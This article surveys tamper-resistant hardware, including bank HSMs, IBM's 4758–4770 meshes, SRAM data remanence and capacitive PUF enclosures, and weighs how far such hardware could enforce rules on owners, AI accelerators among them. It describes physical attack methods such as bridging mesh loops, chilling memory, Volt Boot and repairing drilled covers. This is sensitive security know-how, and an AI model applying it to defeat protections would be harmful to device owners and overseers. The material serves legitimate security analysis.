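# Tamper-resistant chips and tamper-sensing enclosures, and how far they can enforce rules

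## What tamper-resistant hardware is and whom it must resist

Tamper-resistant hardware is computing equipment that protects secrets, or its own correct operation, against people who have physical access to it. The most familiar kind is the chip on a bank card, and similar chips are used in SIM cards, printer cartridges, laptops and car keys. Banks and cloud companies also run hardware security modules (HSMs), self-contained computers that store cryptographic keys and use them inside a protected enclosure. In *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson (2020) puts the number of HSMs in the tens of thousands and single-chip devices in the billions.

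An ordinary computer has no such protection. Tygar and Yee, who argued for physically shielded processors, pointed out that anyone with physical access to a normal PC can recover encryption keys by altering the operating system on its disk to record keystrokes. Shielded hardware makes this harder, but its builders seldom promise more than that. Smith notes in the encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* (2011) that engineers regard "tamper-proof" as only an aspiration. They talk instead about four techniques: tamper resistance, tamper detection, tamper response and tamper evidence.

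### Four techniques in one device

A bank's PIN module shows how the four differ. When a customer types a PIN at a cash machine, a computer at the bank has to check it, but the bank does not want its own programmers to be able to read the PIN or the keys that protect it. Many banks used the VISA security module for this. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996), an earlier paper with the same main title as the chapter, describes the module as basically a safe with a microcomputer inside. Keeping PINs from staff also had a legal use, because when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank could argue that nobody on its side had known the number.

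A tamper-resistant device is hard to open, probe or alter without destroying what it protects. In the PIN module, the steel case provides this resistance. *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000), a survey by the IBM engineer Weingart, compares this with a bank vault, whose thick material slows attackers down and forces them to bring tools. If a device relies on resistance alone, its owner may never learn of a break-in if the attacker cleans up afterwards.

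Tamper detection means sensing interference while it happens. The VISA module had switches under its lid. A modern equivalent, Thales' *payShield 10K* (2023), has alarms for motion, voltage and temperature.

Tamper response is the automatic action that follows detection. Opening the lid of the VISA module erased the keys by cutting power to the memory that held them. Deliberately erasing secret keys from memory is called zeroization. In its *PTS HSM Technical FAQs* (2021), PCI SSC, the card industry's standards body, requires payment modules to erase their secret keys automatically and immediately when penetrated, whatever else protects the keys. Without automatic erasure, a thief could steal a module and cut it open at leisure to extract the keys.

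Tamper evidence shows an inspector afterwards that someone has interfered with a device. Weingart's examples include seals that tear and white paint that bleeds red when scratched. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes a current module, the nShield Solo XC, whose metal lid comes off so that staff can examine the protective filling underneath. These measures don't stop an attacker, and Weingart warns that without an inspection routine the evidence will never be found.

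### From weighted codebooks to smartcards

For a long time, protecting a secret from capture meant destroying it before the enemy arrived. Navies weighted their codebooks so that crews could throw them overboard. The Russians printed one-time pads, sheets of key material for a single use, on cellulose nitrate, which burns furiously. SIGABA, an American cipher machine, came with thermite charges (Anderson 2001, *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets*). All of these methods needed an operator with time to act, which surprise attacks often didn't allow, so designers made the response automatic. Some mechanical cipher machines lost their key settings when anyone opened the case, and designers of early electronic machines copied the idea.

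The hardware also had to resist insiders. The Walker family sold US Navy key material to the Russians for over 20 years, and after that engineers worried more about keys in transit. According to Anderson's chapter, they aimed to reduce the "street value" of key material to zero by making it either impossible to extract the key from its carrier or obvious to the next person who handled the carrier that the key had been stolen.

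In the 1970s, Mikhail Atalla had the idea of a sealed box to manage bank PINs. The first such modules ran the key memory's power supply through a few lid switches, so opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys. This happened whenever a maintenance crew changed the batteries, and bank staff would load the keys again afterwards. That routine gave the maintenance engineer a chance to tamper with the module, as described below. Makers eventually moved the batteries outside the protected core, as IBM did in its 4758 module, so that nobody had a legitimate reason to open the core.

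Smartcards, developed in France between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s, put the whole arrangement on one chip, with no battery and almost no case. From the late 1980s, phone companies used them as SIMs and satellite broadcasters used them as subscriber cards. In 1986 Anderson, then working as a banker, asked a salesman why the card was secure and was told that the machinery to make one cost $20 million. Industry executives later told him that no customer would pay for serious protection until about 1995. Until then, makers relied largely on the chip's small size, its obscure design and the difficulty of getting chip-testing tools, but pay-television pirates ended that reliance.

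### Access, time and money

The salesman's answer was wrong because it left out who might attack the card, and how. The word "tamperproof" leaves out the same information. Schneier (1999) made the general point in *Attack Trees* that "security" means little until one specifies from whom and for how long.

For hardware, Anderson and Kuhn first ask whether the opponent can be alone with the device. The VISA module was weak by that measure, because a service engineer could disable its sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks accepted this because they kept the module in a supervised computer room and closely controlled service visits. Anderson has since doubted even the supervision, because a guard on minimum wage can hardly tell whether a specialist is using the right tools to repair exotic equipment. Still, the same module that is adequate in a guarded room would give almost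 no protection in an attacker's workshop.

An attack can take little money and time. In the mid-1990s a European signals agency described the Dallas Semiconductor DS5000 series of processors as the most secure on general sale. Kuhn attacked one of these, the DS5002FP, using a student laboratory, an ordinary PC and about $300 of other equipment, with unrestricted access to the device. In under three months he developed a method that extracted all the secrets of some pay-television systems built on the chip.

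A useful statement of strength therefore gives the money and time an attack would take, and the date of the estimate. Anderson has published three assessments of smartcards. In 2001 he knew of no technology that would keep out a skilled and determined attacker. In 2007 he thought such an attacker might be delayed by a year and have to spend over a million dollars, with no certainty of success. By 2020 he judged that attackers were catching up again, and expected the cost of cloning a card to fall through the tens of thousands of dollars. Weingart concludes that anyone relying on such a judgement must repeat it periodically. The US government's standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140, was due for re-evaluation every five years.

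The usual shorthand for attackers comes from IBM engineers, who set out three classes in a 1991 paper on the company's security products:

- Class 1, "clever outsiders", are often very intelligent but may not know the system well, and may have only moderately sophisticated equipment. They tend to exploit a weakness that already exists.
- Class 2, "knowledgeable insiders", have specialised training and experience, potential access to most of the system, and often very good instruments.
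- Class 3, "funded organisations", can assemble teams of specialists with complementary skills, use the most advanced analysis tools and design sophisticated attacks. They may recruit class 2 people.

Anderson judges that a typical microcontroller is meant to stop class 1 attackers, IBM's 4753 module was meant to stop class 2, and the later 4758 was meant to stop class 3.

The scheme assumes that skill, equipment and money go together, which is no longer true. The focused ion beam (FIB) workstation, a laboratory tool that cuts and deposits material on a chip at a scale of nanometres, cost several million dollars in 1996, but Anderson and Kuhn already knew of attackers on low budgets who rented time on one. By 2020 the rent was about $100 an hour. In his chapter, Anderson calls the classes a bit dated because class 1 attackers now rent class 3 equipment, and class 3 has grown beyond national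 laboratories to include commercial competitors and even university teams. He thinks skilled reverse engineers are now the scarce resource. The labels are still useful, but a maker can no longer assume that outsiders will fail for lack of tools.

### Thieves and owners

Tamper-resistant hardware does two jobs that are easy to confuse. One is to keep a secret from a thief. The device's owner wants this protection to work, and will lock the room, check the seals and report a loss. The other job is to make a device follow a rule that its owner would like to break, such as "decode only the channels this customer has paid for".

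The second job is about as old as the personal computer. *Protecting Externally Supplied Software in Small Computers*, an MIT thesis (Kent, 1980), starts from software vendors who wanted customers to run their programs without being able to copy or study them. When the programs ran at a service bureau, a company that sold time on its own computers, the bureau could prevent this. Once customers had machines at home, the vendor needed protection against physical attack by the computer's owner. Kent proposed a "tamper-resistant module" that prevents anyone from reading or changing the data inside while it is intact, and destroys the data if someone breaks in. He left the engineering to others and assumed that they could make such modules as strong as the job required. The case for using hardware to bind owners depends on that large assumption. So do proposals to enforce rules on AI accelerators,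 the specialised chips that train and run AI models, because those rules restrain the company that owns the chips.

Owners are harder to resist than thieves, largely because they can attack the device in private. Schneier and Shostack (1999), in *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do*, a study of threats to smartcards, observe that cardholders can run whatever experiments they like in their own laboratory. No guard is watching, and there is no theft for anyone to report. Tamper evidence helps only if someone other than the owner has the right to inspect the device. The owner also controls the power supply and temperature, so the device has to recognise an attack with very little control over its surroundings.

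An owner may also have spare units to practise on. A thief with one stolen module has no second chance if the alarm erases the keys, whereas an owner with several loses only one and learns where the sensor was. Such practice is normal among people who attack chips. A Cambridge team that reconstructed chip layouts in the 1990s needed two weeks for an Intel 80386 processor, and usually went through about six copies of a chip before getting the result right. According to Anderson and Kuhn, designers of nuclear weapon locks assume that a renegade government would sacrifice several stolen bombs to get one that works.

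Erasing keys may not be the right response to tampering. It stops a thief who wants the key, but it restrains an owner only if the device is useless without the key, as a subscriber card is. An owner who wants a chip for computing loses nothing if it still computes after its keys are erased.

How much an owner gains by breaking a device's protection varies. Breaking into your own SIM only lets you charge calls to your own account, so hardly anyone bothered. Pay-television cards often shared one secret, so breaking one card let pirates make any number of copies. Giving every device its own key limits that damage, but an owner with a cheap attack can still repeat it on every device in their fleet. Some owners may also have a legal right to try, as Anderson notes of people who defeat the chips in printer cartridges.

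Many real devices do both jobs to some degree. The PIN module guards against burglars, but banks bought it because they did not trust one another's programmers, and Anderson found in his talk that most applications of tamper-resistant hardware involve such mutual mistrust. The purest cases come from arms control, where one state's instrument sits on another state's soil. Anderson and Kuhn knew of only two packages built to withstand a class 3 opponent with unsupervised access. Both were for verifying treaties, and only one went into service. It was a seismic sensor for a nuclear test ban, in a steel tube at the bottom of a drill hole backfilled with concrete. The sensor could detect anyone digging towards it, and inspectors could arrive at random. Very little commercial hardware can be used under those conditions. After reading a draft of their paper, a senior official at a military agency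 told them that chip contents cannot be kept from a capable, motivated opponent, and that one can only impose cost and delay.

### Keys, signatures, secure boot and attestation

The hardware usually guards a key, a long number that controls a cryptographic calculation. With a symmetric key, the same number encrypts and decrypts, so everyone involved must hold a copy. If thousands of devices share one key, breaking into any one of them compromises the whole system. Public-key cryptography instead pairs a private key, which never needs to leave its device, with a public key that anyone may have. Anderson and Kuhn recommended it because it lets designers reduce the number of shared secrets.

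A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message. Anyone with the public key can check it, and the check fails if someone has altered the message or signed it with a different key.

Secure boot uses signatures to control which software a device will run. The maker fixes a public key in the chip, along with a small starting program that nobody can change. When the device is switched on, this program checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it, that piece checks the one after, and so on up to the operating system. The public key is not secret, so an attacker tries to replace it or make the chip skip a check. Anderson points out in his chapter that secure boot needs no high-grade physical protection if the enemy is malware, which arrives as software. It needs stronger physical protection against an owner who can tamper with the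 hardware.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. The device computes a short fingerprint of the software it has started and signs it with a private key that the maker has certified. A distant party, such as a bank, film distributor or regulator, checks the signature and decides whether to trust the machine. But a valid signature proves only that somebody used the key. Schneier and Shostack pointed out that a rogue smartcard can misreport its software and that the terminal cannot inspect the card to check. An owner who extracts the private key from one device can make any computer sign in that device's name and report software it is not running, until someone notices and cancels the key.

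## Battery-powered enclosures that sense intrusion and erase their keys

An attestation signature is only as trustworthy as the enclosure protecting the key that produced it. Since the 1980s, the strongest commercial enclosures have used the same design. A mesh of fine conductors surrounds the electronics, and a battery-powered circuit monitors the mesh constantly. If the circuit detects an intrusion, it cuts power to the memory holding the keys, which erases them.

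### From a cut to an empty memory

In the simplest mesh, one long conductor carries a small current back and forth over the surface of the device. If someone cuts the conductor, the current stops. Customers can wire an external detector that works on the same principle to one of Thales' modules. The *Hardware Reference* specifies a closed circuit for the untampered state and an open circuit for the tampered one.

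An attacker can defeat a plain loop by bridging two points and cutting the stretch between them, so better designs also measure the loop's resistance. Weingart recommends a conductor with high resistance along its whole length, because a bridge then removes a measurable amount of resistance. He also suggests folding the conductor back on itself so that neighbouring strands are electrically far apart and a tool that touches both causes a large change in resistance.

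Suppose, as an illustration, that an intact mesh has a resistance of 1 megohm and is in series with a fixed 1-megohm resistor across a 3-volt battery. The voltage where they join is

V = 3 × R / (R + 1)

where R is the resistance of the mesh in megohms. With the mesh intact, V is 1.5 volts. Cutting the conductor makes R practically infinite, and V climbs towards 3 volts. Bridging a fifth of the conductor lowers R to 0.8 and V to about 1.33 volts. A comparator is a circuit that signals which of two voltages is higher. Two comparators, set at 1.43 and 1.57 volts, would catch both the cut and the bridge.

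A capacitive mesh uses pairs of conductors that don't touch. Each pair stores a little charge, and the amount depends on the length of the conductors, the gap between them and the material in the gap. Cutting a conductor shortens it, and drilling replaces the material in the gap with air or metal, so both change the capacitance. Measuring capacitance requires a changing signal, which complicates the circuit.

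When a comparator trips, the device must erase its keys. Smith and Weingart (1999), in *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor*, describe how the IBM 4758, which they helped design, does this. The keys are stored in static RAM (SRAM), which needs power to hold data. The alarm circuit switches the memory's power pin from the battery to ground, which engineers call crowbarring. At the same time, it isolates the memory's data, address and control lines, because current entering through them could keep the memory powered. It also holds the rest of the device in reset. The erasure doesn't involve the processor, so a crash or a deliberate fault in the processor can't prevent it.

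The protected memory can be small, because the 4758 can encrypt a large amount of data with a key held in battery-backed SRAM and store the result in ordinary flash memory. An alarm erases the key, which leaves the encrypted data in flash but makes them unreadable.

Some designs overwrite the memory instead, usually with zeros and then ones. Weingart notes that government specifications have favoured this method, but it needs dependable power until the overwriting is finished, and an attack may well disrupt that power. He considers physical destruction the only completely reliable form of erasure. According to Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance*, some military devices keep each memory chip in a steel can with a thermite charge sized to destroy the chip without releasing gas from the can.

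The alarm circuit typically grounds the memory in well under a millisecond, but the memory can keep its data for seconds afterwards. In the example above, if the mesh has a stray capacitance of 100 picofarads, V leaves the permitted band about 5 microseconds after a cut and about 25 microseconds after the bridge. A low-power comparator typically adds between a few microseconds and a few tens of microseconds, and the transistor that grounds the memory adds less than one. Skorobogatov (2002), in *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, tested eight SRAM chips made between 1987 and 2000. At room temperature, they kept their data for between 12 milliseconds and 3.5 seconds with the power pin grounded, and for between 37 milliseconds and 13 seconds with it disconnected. An attacker who breaks the mesh has roughly that long to reach the memory and restore its power, so the enclosure has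 to take longer than that to get through after the alarm has gone off.

Purpose-built chips do better, such as the DS5250, a secure microcontroller cited by Skorobogatov (2018) in *Hardware Security Implications of Reliability, Remanence, and Recovery in Embedded Memory*. It wipes its memory within microseconds of a signal on its self-destruct inputs. Skorobogatov also found an inexpensive way to get a similar result from ordinary microcontrollers. He made the supply voltage swing briefly below zero, rather than fall smoothly to zero, to drain the charge from the memory cells. A 5-microsecond swing randomised the SRAM in every model he tested, even in the cold.

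Weingart considered an attack with a shaped explosive charge, which can penetrate at nearly 25,000 feet per second, or a centimetre in about 1.3 microseconds. The charge could disable the erasing circuit before that circuit acts. The attacker would then have between a few seconds and a minute to finish entering the package and restore power to the memory.

### Why the battery must never fail

The alarm has to work while the device is in a warehouse or a delivery van, with no mains power and perhaps nobody watching. In the 4758, one battery powers both the alarm circuit and the key memory, so the keys are lost if the battery dies. If the keys were in memory that keeps its contents without power, an attacker could drain the battery, or wait for it to run down, and then open the case without setting off the alarm.

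Staat, Tobisch and colleagues state in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) the general rule that a monitored device must treat even a temporary loss of power as a loss of integrity, because someone could have altered the monitoring system while the power was off.

IBM (2021) warns owners in its installation manual for the 4769 that removing battery power erases the protected memory and leaves the card permanently inoperable. The card gives a low-battery warning below 2.75 volts and treats the batteries as dead below 2 volts. Thales expects the backup battery in its module to last ten years.

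The need for long battery life limits how well the circuit can measure the mesh. The illustrative circuit above draws 1.5 microamps, or about 130 milliamp-hours over ten years, which a large coin cell can easily supply. Finer measurement would generally take more power. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, Obermaier and Immler (2018) see a basic contradiction between making tamper-sensitive measurements and running on the limited power of a backup battery.

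### IBM's enclosures from nichrome wire to the 4770

Most makers keep the insides of their enclosures secret, and Staat and colleagues observe that few details of the designs, or of attacks on them, become public. IBM's engineers published much more than most, so readers can follow one family of products through several rounds of attack and repair.

The lid switches on early modules did not detect an attacker who cut through the case instead of opening it. (Such switches are still in use. Staat and colleagues quote documentation for the module behind Amazon's key-management service, which has a hard metal enclosure, a removable cover and an internal tamper switch.) Makers added light sensors and tilt switches, and later potted the electronics, filling the space around them with a hard, opaque resin such as epoxy. A potted device shows damage, but an attacker with a knife could scrape down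 to a chip and attach a probe. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a set of web pages from 2001, puts the time needed at a few minutes alone with the device. Recording a single bit position of the data during an encryption can be enough to work out the key.

In the mid-1980s, IBM built a prototype called µABYSS, with loops of nichrome wire about 0.08 millimetres thick wound around the electronics and encased in epoxy. The designers expected milling, etching or laser cutting to break the wire and erase the keys. But an attacker could slowly sandblast the epoxy away to expose the wire without breaking it, then bridge it.

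The IBM 4753, launched in 1991, had a metal shield and replaced the wire with a membrane printed with lines of conductive ink. A more durable material of similar chemistry surrounded the membrane, so anything that removed that material would probably break the printed lines too.

The 4758, which reached the market in 1997, made the conductors harder to find. They run in four overlapping zigzag patterns through a flexible urethane sheet, and their material closely resembles both the sheet and the potting around it, so an attacker cutting inwards has difficulty detecting a conductive path, let alone connecting to one. The circuit responds to breaks, short circuits, changes in conductivity and contact between layers. An attacker who gets past one layer therefore has to repeat the work at the next, while the layers already passed may still be live.

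IBM folded the sheet around the electronics and brought a thin flexible cable out between the folds, because a standard connector would have left a hole. It also added solid aluminium shielding and a power-supply filter to hold back signals that might reveal the module's calculations. Anderson explains that the shielding lies inside the mesh because an opponent who could reach it might cut a slot that would act as an antenna.

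Later models kept the same approach. Anderson wrote in 2020 that the 4765 had not changed hugely from the 4758 except for fixes to bugs his group had found. The 4767 has a mesh with voltage and temperature sensors. IBM describes the 4770 on its product page as the latest generation, with sensors against penetration and against manipulation of power or temperature. In its security policy for the 4770, IBM (2023) describes a tamper controller and two circuit boards, one of which holds the battery. Like the 4758, the 4770 meets the highest level of the US government standard of its time. IBM's *4770 Data Sheet* lists it as an option for z16 mainframes.

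### What the lack of a published break is worth

Anderson and his students tried hard to break the 4758 between 2000 and 2005. They extracted keys through flaws in its banking software, but he reports that they "never figured out how to attack the hardware". When Smith and Weingart described their design in 1999, they had not managed to break it either.

This is decent evidence that the 4758 had no physical weakness that a good university laboratory would find in a few years. It is much weaker evidence that the module could resist an intelligence agency, or a company with a large budget and a stack of modules to destroy. Such an attacker might well keep a success secret. The software flaws also gave attackers a cheaper way in, so they had less reason to spend money on a physical attack. The evidence grows weaker with time, as laboratory tools improve.

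Skorobogatov (2018), in *Is Hardware Security prepared for unexpected discoveries?*, removed the packaging from a chip while it was running, which engineers had commonly believed was impossible. The chip was in a Vasco Digipass 270, a pocket device that helps people prove their identity when logging in. The device keeps its signing key in battery-powered SRAM, under epoxy, and taking out the battery for more than a few seconds destroys the key. With unrestricted access to the device and ordinary chip-laboratory chemicals, he exposed the chip in several minutes of etching, and the device still worked afterwards.

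He did not read the key. That would have required probing the chip, using a laser cutter to get through its surface layer, or a focused ion beam if the chip had very small features. The Digipass had no tamper-sensing mesh. The wires in its epoxy only connected the chip to the circuit board.

Anderson concludes from the Digipass experiment that a decent laboratory can attack live circuits protected by wires in epoxy. This is a serious worry for designs like µABYSS, because the Digipass's metal wires survived the etching. The result can't be assumed to hold for the 4758, whose conductors are made of a material similar to the potting, so a chemical that dissolved the potting would probably damage them too. Still, Skorobogatov thinks the result may have consequences for HSMs, and any security argument that assumed a live chip could not be uncovered now needs another basis.

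### Data that outlast the power

An alarm doesn't protect the keys if an attacker can still read them after the power is gone. This persistence of data, called remanence, has several causes.

Burn-in can leave traces of a key in memory. If an SRAM cell holds the same value for years, the constant stress slightly changes its transistors, and the cell then tends to take that value at power-up. Gutmann's *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices* discusses physical causes such as hot carriers, which are energetic charges that alter a transistor's properties. Anderson describes a security module that had run for some years with the same master keys. When the power came on, about 90% of the relevant memory bits took the values of the old key.

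Ninety percent is enough. Skorobogatov worked through the case of a 128-bit key in his 2002 paper. If 115 bits are right and 13 are wrong, the attacker doesn't know which 13, but the number of ways to choose them is

128! / (115! × 13!) ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁷, or about 2⁵⁸.

Ten thousand computers, each testing a billion keys a second, could test all these possibilities in about 6 hours. If only 103 bits (80%) are right, there are about 2.5 × 10²⁶ possibilities, and the same computers would need roughly 800,000 years. An eraser therefore has to corrupt a substantial share of the bits, but not all of them.

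To prevent burn-in, the 4758's software periodically flips every stored bit, so no cell holds one value for years. The Cambridge web pages compare this kind of measure to a screen saver.

Cold is another cause. An SRAM cell stores its bit as a small charge, which leaks away through the transistors once the power is off. Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, in *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, express the time the data last as

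t ∝ C × V × exp(qVₜ / ηkT)

where C is the capacitance of the cell, V the supply voltage, Vₜ the voltage at which its transistors switch on and T the absolute temperature. The other symbols are the charge of an electron (q), Boltzmann's constant (k) and a factor that depends on the transistor (η). Since T is in the denominator of the exponent, cooling the chip increases the time steeply.

Hoque and colleagues stored a black-and-white picture of Einstein in a microcontroller's SRAM and switched the power off for longer and longer intervals. At room temperature the picture began to degrade after about 14 milliseconds and was gone by 45. At −25°C it was still almost perfect after 600 milliseconds. In 2018 Skorobogatov tested other microcontrollers and also found that SRAM kept its data longer when cold, though he measured the time until half the cells had lost their state.

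| Microcontroller | Room temperature | In the cold | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP430F112 | about 8 milliseconds | seconds at −30°C | Skorobogatov |
| MC68HC908AZ60A | about half a second | minutes at −30°C | Skorobogatov |
| MSP430F5529 | all data gone after 45 milliseconds | almost no loss at 600 milliseconds, −25°C | Hoque and colleagues |

Chilling a module before breaking in gives an attacker more time to reach the memory chips and power them elsewhere. Engineers knew this by the 1980s, and their rule of thumb was that the danger began at about −20°C. The 4758 has a sensor that erases the keys if the temperature falls too low, while the SRAM can still be cleared. Many other devices used −20°C as their limit.

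Skorobogatov's 2002 tests undermined the rule, because several chips held data for dangerously long periods at temperatures above −20°C. Chips that drew less power generally held data longer, which fits the leakage explanation. Retention time also varied between versions of the same product, presumably because manufacturers don't control it. Anderson warns that a security product may pass a remanence test with one make of chip but fail with chips of the same make bought a year later.

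Sources disagree on whether newer chips lose data faster when power is cut. Anderson had the impression that chips kept data longer after losing power as their features shrank. Hoque and colleagues compared three chips from one manufacturer, with features of 250, 150 and 90 nanometres, and found that the smallest features lost data fastest. Both could be right for the chips concerned, since leakage depends on the transistor's design as well as its size. A designer will therefore have to test the actual chips.

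Weingart describes how X-rays can also imprint the contents of memory so firmly that neither removing the power nor overwriting clears them. The 4758 therefore has a radiation sensor that triggers erasure. This type of sensor measures the intensity at each moment, so weak radiation over a long time might imprint the memory without setting off the sensor. A sensor that added up the total dose would be better, but in 2000 Weingart knew of none that was small, cheap and low-powered enough.

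Cutting the main power may not cut power to the memory, because modern chips often have separate supplies for different parts. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes an attack, Volt Boot, that uses this separation to keep on-chip memory powered while the rest of the system restarts. The attack needs physical access but no cooling. An enclosure's alarm therefore has to act on every supply that reaches the keys.

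### False alarms

All these sensors can go off when nobody is attacking. Suppose an operator has 100,000 devices and each has a 0.1% chance of a false trip in a year. Then 100 devices would lose their keys every year, or about two a week. To cut that to one a year, the operator would need a false-trip rate of 0.001%.

If the trips are independent, the yearly total would vary by about 10 either way by chance alone. A dishonest owner could therefore destroy several devices while practising an attack and report them as false alarms without making the total look unusual.

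A wider tolerance reduces false trips but lets smaller intrusions through. For ordinary electrical noise, a fairly small loss of sensitivity prevents most false trips. A circuit that reads its mesh once a second takes about 31.5 million readings a year. If the readings are independent and the noise follows a normal distribution, a 0.1% yearly false-trip rate requires a threshold about 6.6 standard deviations from the average. Raising the threshold to 7 standard deviations cuts false trips roughly tenfold.

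Weingart's survey gives several examples of how sensors can fail under real conditions. An infrared motion sensor can trip when the first sunlight of the day comes through a window. A piezoelectric sheet, a plastic film that produces a voltage when pressed, can react to harmless vibration and still miss a slow puncture. Power surges and electromagnetic interference also cause trouble, but Anderson considers temperature the worst problem.

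An aircraft hold can get as cold as −40°C, so a module that erases its keys at −20°C may arrive dead even if no one has tampered with it. Anderson's group has bought modules on eBay that arrived dead. IBM's 4769 has a shipping range of −34°C to +60°C, so a hold at −40°C would be too cold even for that. Lowering the temperature that triggers erasure would make delivery easier, but it would also let an attacker chill the memory further before the module erased its keys.

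The conflict is sharper for military equipment, which Anderson says must work from −55°C to +155°C. An alarm set at −20°C would go off during permitted use, and one set below −55°C would leave an attacker a wide range of temperatures in which some SRAM holds data for a long time. This helps explain the appeal of the thermite charge, which destroys the memory at any temperature.

IBM installed the 4758's keys at the factory, even though this meant the module had to stay within its safe temperature range from then on. Shipping the module without keys and loading them on arrival would have avoided alarms in transit. Smith and Weingart rejected this because someone could alter an empty module on the way and reassemble it well enough to pass inspection, and the customer would then load keys into a compromised device.

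The 4758 avoids some unnecessary erasures by responding in stages. If the voltage falls below the operating level, as it does at every normal shutdown, the processor stops until the voltage recovers. Moderate overheating also stops it. The module erases its keys if the voltage is too high or the temperature goes beyond the storage limits. This works for conditions that do no lasting harm, but if the mesh is broken, the module has no time to check whether an attack is real.

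Reloading the keys safely after a false alarm is difficult because it is hard to prove that the alarm was false. The module has erased the secrets that could have identified it as genuine, and an attacker who has taken a module apart can copy everything that remains. Smith and Weingart designed a recovery procedure that would have marked a revived module with a new certificate, so that others could treat it with caution. IBM's support team judged the risk too great and decided not to offer it. If the 4769's sensors trip, whether through tampering or by accident, the card cannot be recovered and the owner needs a new one.

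Obermaier and Immler add that batteries make a system less robust, prevent long storage and complicate shipping. They would rather see engineers work on battery-free enclosures whose physical structure supplies the key.

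## Enclosures whose own structure is the key, and radio sensing

Obermaier and Immler were already building an enclosure of this kind. Its wrapping contains fine copper tracks that differ slightly from one enclosure to the next, because no factory can etch copper perfectly evenly. A chip inside measures these differences and computes a secret key from them. Engineers call such a structure a physical unclonable function (PUF).

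The device keeps its other secrets in ordinary memory, encrypted with this key. The key exists only while the device is running, so the chip has to measure the wrapping again at every start. A hole drilled through the wrapping changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer compute the key, even if the device was switched off when the attacker drilled.

An enclosure without a battery avoids the storage and shipping problems of battery-powered meshes, but it cannot react to an attack while the device is switched off. The encrypted secrets remain stored in the device, and the attacker can spend months trying to repair the damage or measure the wrapping from outside. The protection depends on both the repair and the measurement being very hard.

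### From copper tracks to a key

The group's first design, *B-TREPID* (2018), was an envelope wrapped around the whole device. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) instead used a pair of covers, one above the circuit board and one below, which ordinary flexible-circuit factories can make. Each cover has a layer of 16 driving tracks over a layer of 16 receiving tracks, all 0.1 millimetres wide. Every driving track crosses every receiving track about 1,800 times, and together those crossings act as a capacitor of about 50 picofarads.

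The chip drives the tracks in pairs, using mirror-image signals. If both tracks in a pair had the same capacitance to a receiving track, their currents would cancel there, so any remaining current shows the difference in capacitance. Eight pairs and 16 receiving tracks give 128 differences, each typically about 30 femtofarads, less than a thousandth of the capacitance itself. The chip then subtracts each pair's average from its 16 values, which removes shifts that affect the whole pair, including most of the drift with temperature.

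Next, the chip quantises the values by dividing their range into 40 intervals of about 6.6 femtofarads each and replacing every value with the number of its interval. Noise could push a value near a boundary into the next interval, so the device records at the factory how far each value lies from the middle of its interval and later corrects for that offset. With this correction, at most about one value in a thousand is wrong at room temperature.

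*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) handles the remaining errors with a method called fuzzy commitment. At the factory, the device picks a random secret and adds redundancy to it with an error-correcting code. It then stores the difference between the interval numbers and the coded secret as helper data. At each start, the device subtracts the helper data from the new interval numbers, which gives the coded secret plus any errors. The code removes the errors if there aren't too many.

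As a toy example, suppose there are five readings, each a digit from 0 to 7, and the arithmetic wraps around so that 8 counts as 0. The secret is the digit 3, and the code repeats it five times. If the factory readings are 5 1 6 2 7, subtracting 3 3 3 3 3 gives the helper data 2 6 3 7 4. At start-up, the device subtracts the helper data from its new readings and takes the most common digit as the secret.

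| Situation | New readings | After subtracting helper data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 5 1 6 2 7 | 3 3 3 3 3 | 3 |
| Warm day | 5 2 6 2 7 | 3 4 3 3 3 | 3 |
| Large hole | 0 4 6 1 2 | 6 6 3 2 6 | 6, which is wrong |
| Small hole | 0 4 6 2 7 | 6 6 3 3 3 | 3 |

Someone who steals the helper data learns how the readings differ from one another, but any of the eight digits could still be the secret.

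In the real device, the recovered secret decrypts all the other keys. If the decryption fails, the device raises an alarm and erases its secrets.

The small hole in the last row shows the central dilemma, which is that the key has to survive heat and ageing but not drilling. This code corrects errors regardless of their cause, so if it can correct any two errors, it also corrects the errors from a hole that ruins only two readings.

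### Heat, ageing and drill holes

Immler and colleagues tested three covers between −20°C and +60°C. Typically, fewer than three to five of the 128 values fell in the wrong interval. They also aged some covers with repeated spells at 90°C in humid air and 110°C in dry air. Most values returned almost exactly to their starting points. The exceptions were in flaps at the edges, which the team had left loose so that it could remove the covers later.

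Garb and colleagues found larger shifts in temperature data from the same project. At 60°C most values had moved by up to about 9 femtofarads, which is more than one interval, and the worst by about 20, which is three. An error-correcting code that tolerated all of these shifts would also tolerate a good deal of drilling.

A hole 0.3 millimetres wide cuts at least one driving track and one receiving track. This ruins the 16 differences measured with the driving track's pair and the 8 measured on the receiving track. One difference belongs to both groups, so 23 are lost in all. Immler and colleagues cautiously estimate that each difference has 3.46 bits of unpredictability, so an attacker would have to guess about 80 bits. They also drilled holes and then repaired the tracks. The last column below shows how long the ten thousand computers imagined in the previous section would need to try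 every possibility.

| Attack on the cover | Differences ruined | Bits to guess | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, no repair | at least 23 | 80 | about 3,800 years |
| 5 mm hole, tracks repaired | 18 | 62 | about 5 days |
| 0.3 mm hole, tracks repaired | 8 | 28 | well under a second |

The repaired holes are worrying, although the team made the attacks easier for itself. Before the 5-millimetre attack, it had opened up the target chip, left out the heatsink and reconnected the inner tracks with the cover off. For the small repaired hole, it used its knowledge of the cover's actual values to choose the location. A separate check on the full capacitances, rather than the differences, would still have exposed both attacks when the device started. But that check only raises an alarm and adds nothing to the key, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who took the measurements without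 running the device's own software.

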